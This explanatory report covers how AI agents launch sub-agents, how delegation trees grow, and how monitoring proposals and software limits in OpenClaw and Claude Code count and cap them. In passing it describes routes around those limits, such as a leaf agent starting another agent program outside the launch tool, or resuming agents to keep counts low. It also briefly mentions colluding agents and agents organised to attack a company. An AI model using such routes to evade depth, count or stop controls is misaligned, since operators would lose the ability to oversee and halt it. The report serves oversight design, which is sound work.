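# Monitoring and limiting AI agents that launch other agents

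## How one AI agent comes to run many

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. When asked why a program crashes, an ordinary chatbot gives an explanation, but an agent may repair the program, because it can read the files, run the tests, change the code and run the tests again. The developer chooses which tools to connect, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. In several current products, one of these tools starts another agent. That second agent may have the same tool, so a single request can lead to hundreds of agents working.

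This makes it hard to write rules for agents. Many rules apply only above a threshold, where an authority or a piece of software flags an agent or its operator, pauses it, or puts it under extra duties. If the threshold is a hundred agents, somebody has to decide what counts as one agent, which is hard when a program starts forty helpers, discards them after two minutes and starts forty more.

### Agents, instances and sub-agents

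There is no sharp line between an agent and other software. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define an agent as a system with a relatively high degree of agency. A system has more agency when it acts on the world directly, when its goals take a long time to reach, and when people seldom step in or tell it how to reach them. An image classifier has little agency because it only labels what it receives. A foundation model, the large general-purpose model behind a product such as ChatGPT, also has little on its own. It becomes more of an agent through scaffolding, the surrounding program that supplies it with instructions, memory and tools.

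Engineers tend to use a shorter definition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as large language models using tools in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, the scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

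The text that builds up in this way is the agent's context, and the maximum length a model allows for it is the context window. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context and history. Many instances can share one model, so two instances may have identical parameters while neither has any trace of what the other has read or done. This causes much of the difficulty with counting discussed later.

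A sub-agent is an instance that another agent launched to do part of its task. The originating agent is the one at the top, which a person or an ordinary program launched. The principal is the person or organisation they all act for.

### How a launch works

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, the parent agent calls a tool named Agent with a prompt describing the task. Claude Code then starts a new instance, the sub-agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sub-agent starts with its own standing instructions, the prompt, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not start with the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already read. If the parent spent an hour finding out which file contains the fault, the parent has to include that in the prompt.

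The sub-agent then runs its own loop. It may open dozens of files, but their contents stay in its context. Only its final message returns to the parent, as the result of the parent's tool call. Anthropic warns that the parent may summarise this message before answering the user.

Some information is lost at every hand-over, both when instructions go down and when results come back up. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for another agent program, results move up a deeper tree one level at a time, and each agent receives reports only from the agents it launched itself. A user at the top of three layers is therefore reading a summary of summaries, which is fine for getting work done but a poor basis for finding out afterwards which agent did what.

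Claude Code also lets a parent run sub-agents in two nonstandard ways, both of which matter when counting agents. It can create a fork, which is a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. It can also resume a finished sub-agent, which keeps its identifier and history, whereas a fresh launch would create a new instance.

The model often decides when to launch other agents. In Claude Code, Claude chooses when to launch sub-agents and how many to launch. OpenAI was at first more restrictive with Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's May 2026 guide, *Subagents*, told users that Codex would launch sub-agents only when they explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI had added a setting called Ultra, under which ChatGPT may delegate on its own initiative when parallel agents would make the work notably faster or better. As a result, a user can now become the principal of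 several agents without having asked for more than one.

### Why developers want more than one

One reason to use sub-agents is to keep the main agent's context window clear. A long session fills up with test logs and abandoned searches, and the useful material gets lost among them, a problem OpenAI's guide calls "context pollution". A sub-agent keeps the logs and searches in its own context and returns a paragraph. Sub-agents can also save time. If a code review needs checks of style, security and test coverage, three sub-agents can work at the same time, and the review takes as long as the slowest of them. Developers can also give each sub-agent its own role, with instructions the others don't need and with fewer tools. For example, a sub-agent that reviews documents can have permission to read files but no way to change them.

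There is some evidence that the arrangement works. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team in which Claude Opus 4 led sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running Opus 4. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and did not find them.

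I would not lean too hard on that figure, a reader might fairly object, since Anthropic designed both the system and the test.

The company's own analysis partly supports the objection. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) Much of the benefit of using a team of agents may therefore come simply from more computation. In Anthropic's data, agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many.

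It is still unclear whether very large teams are worth it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced most of the gain. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. On a few benchmarks, however, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents even when the single agents had ample time and resources.

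The teams have grown anyway. In Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, one orchestrating agent directs up to 300 sub-agents at once. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems there, conceded that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but nobody had run the comparison because it would have cost too much. The number of agents on a task is thus weak evidence of how large or important the task is. Early versions of Anthropic's research system launched 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The engineers fixed this by adding guidance to the prompts to use one agent for a plain fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

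### The shape of a delegation tree

Suppose a user asks an agent for a briefing on the heat pump market. The agent, acting as an orchestrator, plans the briefing and launches a researcher agent to gather sales figures. The researcher launches a searcher agent to look through official statistics. The searcher reports to the researcher, which reports to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator writes the briefing.

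The line from the user through the orchestrator and researcher to the searcher is a delegation chain. An agent's depth is the number of launches between it and the originating agent, so the orchestrator is at depth 0, the researcher at depth 1 and the searcher at depth 2. An agent's fan-out is the number of sub-agents it launches directly, which here is one each for the orchestrator and the researcher. The delegation tree consists of all the agents descended from the originating agent and the links showing which agent launched which.

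This tree is a single line. If the researcher launches three searchers, one for each of three countries, its fan-out rises to three and the tree branches. The tree now has five agents, including the orchestrator, and three chains, but its greatest depth is still 2. OpenAI's programming guide *Multi-agent* writes such positions as paths, like those for folders on a computer. In that notation, the original searcher would be `/root/researcher/searcher`, which lists its chain from the originating agent down.

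Trees grow quickly. Let every agent launch b sub-agents, down to a maximum depth d. There are b agents at depth 1. Each of them launches b more, which makes b² at depth 2, and so on down to b^d at the bottom. The originating agent can therefore have

b + b² + … + b^d

descendants, which for b greater than 1 equals b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1). With a fan-out of five, the numbers are these:

| Maximum depth | Agents in the lowest layer | All descendants |
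|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 |

Adding depth increases the number of agents more than widening the fan-out does. With a fan-out of five and a depth of 2, the total is 30. Doubling the fan-out to ten raises it to 110, while adding one more layer at the old fan-out raises it to 155. In the full tree of depth 5, four-fifths of the agents are in the lowest layer, furthest from the person who made the request.

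In real trees, most agents launch fewer sub-agents than they could, so the formula gives only a maximum. Even that maximum holds only if the fan-out counts every launch an agent makes. Some software instead caps how many sub-agents an agent can have active at once; OpenClaw's default is five. An agent under that kind of cap can launch five, wait for them to finish and launch five more, so the cap does not limit the total it launches over a day. A June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Subagents* warned that greater depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, and that a cap on simultaneous agents does not remove the cost.

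### Limiting, attributing and counting

People who worry about these trees want different things. Some want to limit a tree by bounding how many agents it contains or what they can do and spend. Some want attribution, which links an action or a cost to the agent, task and principal it came from. Others need to count, which means deciding how many agents a tree amounts to when a rule has a threshold. The heat pump example shows that a good answer to one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

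Limits on depth and fan-out don't help identify whose request led to an agent's action. An operator might allow a depth of 2 and a fan-out of one, with software enforcing both, and the searcher could still upload a confidential spreadsheet to a public website without exceeding either limit. If two colleagues' requests were passing through the same searcher that afternoon, the log may correctly record the upload, the time and the company account but be consistent with either person's task.

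Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this. They imagine two delegations to one agent that overlap in time, and a log of six actions across three office tools. One way to divide the actions between the delegations is to follow the chains of calls in the log. Another is to assign everything in one tool to the first delegation and the rest to the second. Both fit the log exactly, because it doesn't record which delegation each action belonged to. Software therefore has to record the delegation at the moment of the action, since later analysis cannot be relied on to recover it.

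Even if the operator records every action's full chain back to the user, those records don't stop the researcher agent from launching fifty searchers. If each agent launched five others, down to a depth of five, the operator would have to pay for 3,905 sub-agents, even though every one of them was properly labeled.

Attribution makes it easier to stop a tree of agents once something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that stopping an agent may mean stopping its sub-agents too, and they wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking. Such methods have since improved within single products. Anthropic's toolkit, for instance, marks messages from a sub-agent with an identifier for the parent's tool call. But a product's launch tool can't record a launch that bypasses it, as when an agent starts a copy of itself by sending requests directly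 to the model's programming interface.

Even if nothing goes wrong, the limits hold and the records are complete, the number of agents a user is running depends on what is counted. In the original example of three agents, there are three instances, two sub-agents, one delegation tree and one principal. OpenAI's setting for simultaneous sub-agents applies to the two sub-agents, since it covers all descendants but leaves out the originating agent. A rule for anyone who runs more than two agents would apply to this user only if it counted instances. Better records would not settle which count to use, because the facts are not in dispute.

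The total number of agents also depends on whether the researcher launches new agents or resumes old ones. If it launches ten searchers one after another, no more than three agents ever run at once, but twelve have run by the end. If it launches one searcher and resumes it nine times, the total is only three, for much the same work. An operator who wanted to stay under a threshold could therefore switch to resuming agents without losing much.

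Choosing a unit doesn't solve the other problems. A rule that counts by principal depends on reliably attributing agents to their principals, and a rule that counts by tree will miss agents that cooperate across trees. Agents have already cooperated on a large scale, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

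## A 2024 proposal to flag agents that run many sub-agents

In January 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed treating a large number of sub-agents as a warning sign. Most of the products that now launch sub-agents did not yet exist, and they noted that agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. They reasoned that an agent might start sub-agents if doing so was cheap and fast, either by calling copies of itself or by training or programming new agents. Each sub-agent is another point of failure because it may malfunction, fall under an attacker's control, or do something the user never wanted. Sub-agents that nobody can detect also make the original agent harder to stop.

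Chan and colleagues set out a range of measures that would show who uses agents, and where, why and how. They asked for more research into the drawbacks before anyone adopted these measures, so it is a little unfair to test the idea as if it were a finished rule. But anyone who writes such a rule will have to settle what they left open, starting with how many sub-agents an agent must run before it is flagged.

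### Influence as a reason to flag

Chan and colleagues suggest that monitoring software could flag an agent that exerts significant influence in its environment. Their four examples of what might count are economic transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power, "running a large number of sub-agents", and interacting with many physical systems at once. The suggestion about sub-agents takes up only part of a sentence, and they don't say how many sub-agents are a large number.

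The argument for flagging is that influence in this sense, though not harmful in itself, magnifies a failure, whatever its cause. An agent that directs eighty sub-agents to contact eighty suppliers may be doing exactly what a purchasing manager asked for. But if the agent has misread the request and tells them to cancel the orders, eighty cancellations go out instead of one. The risk is greater when the sub-agents are copies of one model, because agents that share a component may share its weaknesses. A misleading web page that fools one of the copies will probably fool many of the others.

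Of the four examples, however, only a large payment and a command to a physical machine are effects on the world. Computing power and sub-agents are resources, which an agent may use to great effect or none.

### From identifier to pause

First, the deployer (the company that runs the agent and offers it to users) attaches an identifier to some of the agent's outputs. For example, it might add a short header to each request the agent sends to a supplier's website. An identifier may reveal only that an AI agent is involved, or it may point to a particular instance. Counting sub-agents requires the second kind, and cryptography may be necessary to show that the identifier is genuine.

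The identifier is linked to an agent card, a record that could list the agent's goal, tools, permissions and set lifetime, the people and companies involved, and whether a user or another agent deployed the instance. That last entry would show which agents are sub-agents. The card would also have to name the parent, because the entry, taken literally, records only whether another agent deployed the instance. If forty cards all read "deployed by another agent", the deployer knows that it has forty sub-agents but not whether one agent launched them all or forty agents launched one each.

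Automated software then checks activity as it happens, so the deployer does not need to keep a full log. Chan and colleagues think this suits clear rules, such as limits on tools or caps on usage. The software may have to combine data from several agents, because some problems don't show up in any single agent's data. For example, agents that collude to raise prices may each look normal until someone compares their price movements. The software could use identifiers to work out which agents took part, and raise a flag when their combined activity passes a threshold.

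The proposal also describes part of the difficulty with resumed agents. A user can start a new agent with the same inputs and memory as an old one, so the proposal suggests that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other. A deployer who follows that advice might count two instances as one agent.

Once the software flags an activity, the deployer could pause it until the user explicitly approves it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a bank that monitors transactions and temporarily suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The bank lifts the suspension once the customer confirms that the payment is genuine. The comparison fits a user who doesn't know that a short request has set off sixty sub-agents, which can easily happen now that some products delegate without being asked.

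Asking the user to confirm works less well for other users. The bank's check is useful because the customer is not the thief and has every reason to refuse, but a user who is deliberately running a scam with 200 sub-agents will approve them. Pausing an agent may also leave its sub-agents running, whereas a bank only has to freeze one account. Finally, the user has to understand the question, and a message that 140 sub-agents are active, with a button to continue, gives an honest user little basis for deciding.

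### Privacy, and agents that no deployer runs

The proposal would require deployers to monitor their customers' agents. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of a person's work and errands, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. Agents may also be easier to monitor than people because their activity passes through a few companies, and a government or deployer could abuse that. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting data in proportion to the risk and restricting who sees it. Totals or records without names are enough for many purposes, and an investigator who wanted identifiable records might have to show a compelling need or get a third party's approval.

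A count of an account's sub-agents reveals far less than an agent card with the user's name and goals. The deployer can record that an account had 85 sub-agents at three o'clock without storing anything they wrote.

The larger gap is that a deployer may not be involved at all. People can download some models and run agents on their own machines or on rented ones. They can also build an agent group from several companies' services, so 90 agents may look like three unrelated groups of 30. To reach such agents, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask those customers what visibility measures they have. They also suggest that websites and other services could turn away agents without a trusted identifier.

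Neither is foolproof, as the paper acknowledges. An agent can use a website in a way that imitates a person. A handful of companies dominate rented computing, so surveillance by them would come close to surveillance of much of society, and they would still miss small deployments. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*, a model that can coordinate up to 100 agents is now available with open weights, so other people can download and run it. They might have to supply their own scaffolding, but there would be no deployer to count the sub-agents.

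### The size of agent groups in 2026

Moonshot AI's launch page for Kimi K2.5 gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for a complex task. The model creates and directs the sub-agents itself, without roles or a workflow predefined by a developer. All 100 sub-agents would therefore run under one orchestrator, which is the case Chan and colleagues had in mind. The maximum doesn't show how many sub-agents a typical task uses. If a task reached both maximums, the sub-agents would average only 15 tool calls each.

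A much larger figure comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is whether, under the standard equations for fluid motion, a fluid that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI divided its agents into groups of various sizes and let agents message others in their group. The group that produced the proof had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It reached the result about 88 hours after the first launches. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion output tokens.

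So the 10,000 includes only agents running at the same time in one group, and leaves out the groups that tried other approaches or problems. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these agents launched others. If a person or an ordinary program launched all of them, every one was an originating agent, and a group of 10,000 contained no sub-agents.

In September 2026, Anthropic released its own figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics intended for the public. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. The figure combines agents working on separate tasks, so it doesn't show how large any single delegation tree was.

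The three figures look like steps on one scale, but a rule would have to choose what to count, and then most of the comparison disappears:

| What the rule counts | Kimi K2.5 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group | Anthropic's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents under one originating agent | Up to 100 | Unknown, possibly none | Unknown |
| Agents on one task at the same time | Up to 101 | About 10,000 | Unknown |
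| Agents of one principal at the same time | Depends on the user's other tasks | At least about 10,000 | At least about 30,000 |

### What a number would catch now

A rule that flagged any originating agent with more than 50 sub-agents would catch Kimi K2.5 when it runs as many as it can, which is an ordinary commercial feature, and might miss OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents. A limit of 1,000 agents on one task would flag the OpenAI group but not Kimi's users. A limit of 1,000 agents per principal would flag Anthropic constantly.

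It's not obvious what a pause would accomplish in the last two cases. Chan and colleagues meant their measures to cover agents that a company uses only internally, but their pause relies on the deployer checking with the user. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of its agents, and Anthropic is all three on its internal platform, so each company would be asking itself for permission. An outside evaluator or regulator would have to do the checking.

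Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's controls on its own agents, which focus on what the agents do. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system reviews activity afterwards and selects roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. This system is partly meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so it is the closest of these examples to the combined monitoring that Chan and colleagues imagined.

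These are the company's own figures, and they don't include anything the monitors missed. They still indicate how limited human review is. If people can review 50 cases a week among 30,000 agents, a threshold that harmless projects cross every hour would quickly use up that capacity.

### Counting agents or measuring something else

The main advantage of counting sub-agents is that it's easy. The software that launches them can keep the count, and nobody has to interpret their work. The count also rises before the sub-agents have sent an email or made a payment, when a pause can still prevent the mistake. Sometimes the mistake is launching too many sub-agents, as when Anthropic's research system once launched 50 for simple queries.

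But much routine work needs many agents. Moonshot AI recommends the Kimi swarm for work that divides into parallel parts, which could be as harmless as checking a hundred price lists. Small groups can also do a great deal. In an April 2026 demonstration reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They ran for 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of computing power, and closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. No sensible limit on the number of agents would have flagged a group of nine, though this was one problem and the company ran the demonstration on its own model.

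The number of agents also overstates how much a large group adds. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher whose work is discussed in Understanding AI, borrows a model that economists use for human teams. In its usual form, a team of N works N^λ times as fast as one member. If the members don't interfere with one another, λ is 1, and it falls as interference increases. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On that estimate, 100 agents are 10 to 25 times as fast as one. If the same range held for 10,000 agents, they would be about 100 to 630 times as fast.

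Moonshot AI claims a still lower speed-up, of at most 4.5 times, for its swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, although the largest speed-up and the largest swarm may not have come from the same task. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The strength of the model also matters. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of the Navier–Stokes result to the use of many agents and most of the rest to the model.

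Computing power is harder to disguise than the number of agents, because an operator who resumes old agents to keep the count down still has to pay for the work. Companies that rent out computers can also see heavy use when no deployer is involved. But computing power doesn't reliably measure how much agents can affect the outside world. An agent with access to a company's bank account could empty it with a few lines of text, while the Navier–Stokes agents used an enormous amount of computing power working in isolation on a mathematics problem and had little influence on anything outside.

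Spending could mean the cost of running the agents or the money they pay out or transfer for their principal. The running cost mostly follows computing power and has the same weakness. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", at least a hundred times what Anthropic's nine agents cost. The money that agents pay out or transfer is a much better sign of influence, and a limit on it would catch the emptied bank account, but it would miss an agent that deletes a customer database or publishes confidential files.

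There is a good case that permissions are the best guide to what a single agent could do. The deployer knows them before the agent acts, and Chan and colleagues already put them on the agent card, along with the number of people the system can directly affect. But permissions don't add up to a number. Nobody can say how many permissions to read a file equal one permission to send money, and many agents have wide permissions that they never use.

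Under the 2024 proposal, a large number of sub-agents could be enough for a flag by itself, but the count is more useful when the sub-agents' permissions are also known. Three hundred sub-agents hardly need a pause if they can only read public web pages, but probably do if each can send email from a company's account. A single agent that controls the payroll warrants a check however few others are running. A deployer who made the limit depend on permissions would interrupt far less ordinary work, but would have to keep an accurate card for every sub-agent, including those that exist for only two minutes.

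## Limits on depth and number of sub-agents in OpenClaw and Claude Code

The software that launches sub-agents can also refuse to launch them. This is cruder than the pause Chan and colleagues proposed, but nobody has to keep an agent card or answer a question, and it works even if no deployer is watching. OpenClaw (which people install themselves and talk to through chat apps) and Anthropic's Claude Code both refuse launches that would exceed their limits on the depth of a delegation tree or the number of sub-agents active at once. These limits help a fair amount, but none of them caps the total number of sub-agents a task uses.

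### OpenClaw's limit on depth

OpenClaw's depth setting, `maxSpawnDepth`, has a default of 5 as of October 2026, and users can set it to any whole number from 1 to 5. The main agent is at depth 0. By default, sub-agents at depths 1 to 4 can launch others, and sub-agents at depth 5 cannot. If the user sets the limit to 1, the main agent can still launch sub-agents, but those sub-agents cannot launch others.

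OpenClaw enforces its depth limit through the tools it gives each sub-agent. A sub-agent above the last permitted level, called an orchestrator, gets tools for launching sub-agents, managing them, listing their sessions and reading their histories. A sub-agent at the last level, called a leaf, gets none of these. Withholding the tools is more reliable than a prompt instruction, because a model misled by a web page might ignore the instruction but still couldn't use a tool it doesn't have.

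Changing the depth limit also affects existing sub-agents, because OpenClaw uses the current limit, not the role it recorded at launch. If a user lowers the limit from 5 to 2 because a tree is growing too large, existing sub-agents at depth 2 and deeper lose the tools for launching other agents.

OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026 gave a default depth limit of 1 and recommended 2 for most uses. By September, OpenClaw had raised the default to 5 without changing the permitted range. For users who updated the program and had never changed the setting, the limit rose from one layer of sub-agents to five.

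There are also ways around the limit, since it covers only launches that OpenClaw itself carries out and counts. According to the May documentation, sub-agents kept every tool except those for managing sessions and the system, unless the user restricted them further. A leaf that can run commands could start a different agent program from the command line, unless a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) stopped it. OpenClaw would not register this as a launch.

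Even the approved launching tool can start outside programs, including Claude Code. A Claude Code session that an OpenClaw agent launches at depth 5 would presumably run as the main conversation and restart the depth count at 0. The combined tree of agents could then go deeper than either program allows on its own.

### Limits on active sub-agents

OpenClaw has a separate setting for fan-out, `maxChildrenPerAgent`, which limits only how many active children an agent can have at once. The default is five, and users can choose any number from 1 to 20. The limit applies to each agent separately, so if the main agent launches five orchestrators, each of them can also have five active children.

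A sub-agent that crashes may never report that it has ended, and it could then occupy one of the five places forever. To prevent this, OpenClaw stops counting a run as active if no end has been recorded after a certain time, according to its May documentation. This is sensible, but it makes the count an estimate. A slow sub-agent might drop out of the count while it is still working, and the parent could then launch a sixth.

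Another setting, `maxConcurrent`, limits how many active sub-agents can run at once; others may be waiting their turn. The default is 8. In the May and September documentation, this limit applied across the whole program. In the October documentation, it applies to each launching session, and nested orchestrators do not share the main agent's limit.

That small change in wording makes a very large difference. Combined with the growth formula from the start of the report, the default settings allow the following for one delegation tree:

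| | May 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greatest depth | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Active children per agent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sub-agents executing | 8 overall | 8 overall | 8 per launching agent |
| Most sub-agents unfinished at once | 5 | 3,905 | 3,905 |
| Most sub-agents executing at once | 5 | 8 | At least 3,125 |

The figure of 3,125 is the number of agents in the lowest layer of the full tree, where each of 625 parents has five children running. On default settings, no parent can reach its `maxConcurrent` limit of eight, because it may have only five active children. `maxConcurrent` matters only when the user raises the limit on active children above eight.

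OpenClaw is unlikely to run 3,125 agents on a laptop, because the model provider's rate limits or the user's budget would stop it long before then. The software may also have worked this way already in September, and OpenClaw may simply have corrected the description. But if the October description is right, none of these settings directly limits the size of the whole tree. When the limit applies to each parent, the possible total multiplies with every layer, whereas a global limit of eight stays at eight whatever the tree's shape. At the highest permitted settings, with twenty children per agent and five layers, the possible total is about 3.4 million agents.

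### A hundred sub-agents under a limit of five

Suppose an agent has to find the renewal dates in 100 contracts. It launches five sub-agents with one contract each, waits for all five to finish, and launches five more. After twenty rounds, it has launched 100 sub-agents. It never had more than five active children or a depth above 1, so OpenClaw's limits would not have blocked any of the launches, even with `maxSpawnDepth` at its lowest setting.

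If each sub-agent costs 40 cents, the user pays $40. Someone who read "maximum 5" in the settings as a limit on spending might have expected to pay $2.

Another layer widens the gap. If each of the 100 sub-agents also runs twenty rounds of five, the tree has 100 sub-agents at depth 1 and 10,000 at depth 2, for a total of 10,100. No more than 30 are ever active at the same time.

A cap on active sub-agents limits the rate of work. With a cap of five, sub-agents can do at most 120 agent-hours of work a day, whether five run all day or thousands run briefly. The cap protects the user's computer and slows the growth of the bill enough for somebody to notice that it is rising. OpenClaw's May documentation recommended treating `maxConcurrent` as a "safety valve" because sub-agents share the resources of one running program.

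A limit on the rate only limits the total if the user also limits the time. OpenClaw's `runTimeoutSeconds` setting limits the time for each sub-agent's run, but not for the whole tree, and there is no timeout unless the user sets one. A sample configuration in the documentation sets it to 900 seconds. With that setting, the contract agent could still run for five hours, because each of the twenty rounds gets its own fifteen minutes.

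Capping the total instead, by refusing the 51st launch, would stop an agent halfway through the legitimate task of reading 100 contracts without making it any safer. Reusing agents would also get round this cap, as with the heat pump searchers. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that the same name always returns the same sub-agent. Five recurring names could therefore cover all 100 contracts. A shared limit on spending avoids this problem.

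### Stopping a tree

Chan and colleagues worried that stopping an agent might leave its sub-agents running. In OpenClaw, explicitly cancelling an orchestrator cancels everything below it, and typing `/stop` in the main chat stops the tree of agents started from that chat. Similarly, aborting a parent agent in Cloudflare's toolkit also aborts its children and their children.

When a user resets a conversation, OpenClaw first cancels the conversation's unfinished sub-agents. If it cannot cancel all of them, it reports the failure and leaves the conversation in place, so that the user can see what is still running and try again. If it cleared the conversation anyway, the remaining sub-agents could continue to send emails, for example, while the user saw only an empty conversation.

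Restarting OpenClaw does not reliably stop its sub-agents. According to the May documentation, an interrupted sub-agent can receive an automatic message after the restart telling it to resume. OpenClaw stops resuming a sub-agent only if it repeatedly needs recovery within a short time.

All this depends on OpenClaw's record of which agents belong to the tree. If a leaf starts an agent program from the command line, OpenClaw doesn't record it as a child, so `/stop` might not reach it.

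### Claude Code's changing depth limit

Until June 2026, Claude Code sub-agents could not launch other sub-agents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a blog post from a company that sells add-ons for the program, quotes the old documentation as saying so. Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, the release note of 10 June, announced that sub-agents could now launch their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep.

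Sources give different reasons for allowing nesting and for capping it. Claude Fast quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, as calling nesting a "way to better manage context". It gives sub-agents the same benefit from delegating that the main agent already had. The cap is meant to control the number of agents. Anthropic (2026) says in its digest for that week that the five-level limit is there to prevent "runaway concurrent trees".

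The cap of five layers doesn't seem to have been based on much research. Cherny announced it as a starting point and asked users for feedback. OpenAI had been more cautious with Codex, which according to Claude Fast allowed one layer by default and let users raise the limit.

Anthropic soon took a similar position. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, reports that the 21 July version turned nesting off by default and that users had to set `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` to restore it. Ishikawa works for a company that resells Anthropic's products. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) describes the same new setting.

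The default has since risen to three layers below the main conversation, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Create custom subagents*, which refers to versions as late as 2.1.304. It had earlier gone from one layer to five, then back to one after about six weeks. Any rule that refers to "Claude Code's depth limit" should therefore give a version number.

As in OpenClaw, a sub-agent at the limit normally has no tool for launching others. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation, which keeps the tool in its list but gets an error if it tries to use it. Either way, the sub-agent has to do its part of the work itself and return a single summary.

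### Twenty at once, with exceptions

Version 2.1.217 also introduced a cap on how many sub-agents can run at once. The default is 20, and users can change it to any positive whole number. When 20 sub-agents are running, the next launch fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. Claude is then supposed to do the work itself or ask the user to raise the limit, according to Tech Dev Notes.

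Claude Code's cap covers a whole session, so it works better against deep trees than OpenClaw's limit on each parent. A tree with three full layers, in which each agent has five children, would have 155 sub-agents. OpenClaw's default settings allow that, while Claude Code's would block most of them from running at the same time. However, Claude Code lets one agent directly run 20 sub-agents, while OpenClaw's default limit is five.

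The exceptions are considerable, though:

- Claude Code does not enforce the cap in sessions that use ultracode, one of its effort settings.
- A fork that the user starts by hand takes up a place, but the cap never blocks it.
- Resuming a finished sub-agent also takes up a place without a check. If 20 sub-agents are running and Claude resumes ten old ones, 30 are running.
- Two other features for running groups of agents, called workflows and agent teams, have limits of their own.

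The exception for resumed sub-agents shows that the counting problem can occur within a single program. Claude Code counts a resumed sub-agent towards the cap on running sub-agents, but the cap can't stop a sub-agent from resuming because Claude Code doesn't treat that as a launch.

The cap also applies to each session rather than each person, so somebody with five sessions open can run 100 sub-agents without changing any settings.

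Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total number of sub-agents Claude can launch in a session. For example, Claude could launch 400 in 20 rounds of 20.

Users can limit Claude Code's spending with the `--max-budget-usd` option. Ishikawa lists a fix in version 2.1.217, before which reaching the limit did not stop background sub-agents, which run while the main agent does other work. A user could set a budget of $10 and keep paying for running sub-agents after the session had reached it. Claude Code now refuses to launch new sub-agents once the limit is reached and stops the background ones already running.

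This fault is a good reason to test limits on whole trees of agents, because the option would have appeared to work when tried on a single agent.

Claude Code also caps the number of turns a sub-agent can take, a turn being roughly one pass through its loop. When a sub-agent reaches the cap, Claude Code marks its output as partial. Claude may then resume the sub-agent, so the cap only limits how long it runs before its parent checks on it again.

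### LCM: keeping some of the work

A depth limit applies regardless of what work an agent delegates. A sub-agent at depth 4 that tries to delegate a sensible part of its task is treated the same as one that tries to pass on the whole task and do nothing itself. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) proposes checking the delegated work itself. LCM, or Lossless Context Management, is mainly a way of storing and summarising long sessions. Ehrlich and Blackman built it into Volt, a programming agent made by their company, Voltropy.

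An agent can launch a sub-agent and give it the same task in the same words. If every sub-agent does likewise, they all wait for a result and none of them works. Many programs, including Claude Code, deal with this by limiting the depth of the chain. LCM has no depth limit. Instead, before a sub-agent can launch another, it has to fill in two entries, one for the work it is handing over and one for the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the launch with an instruction to do the task directly.

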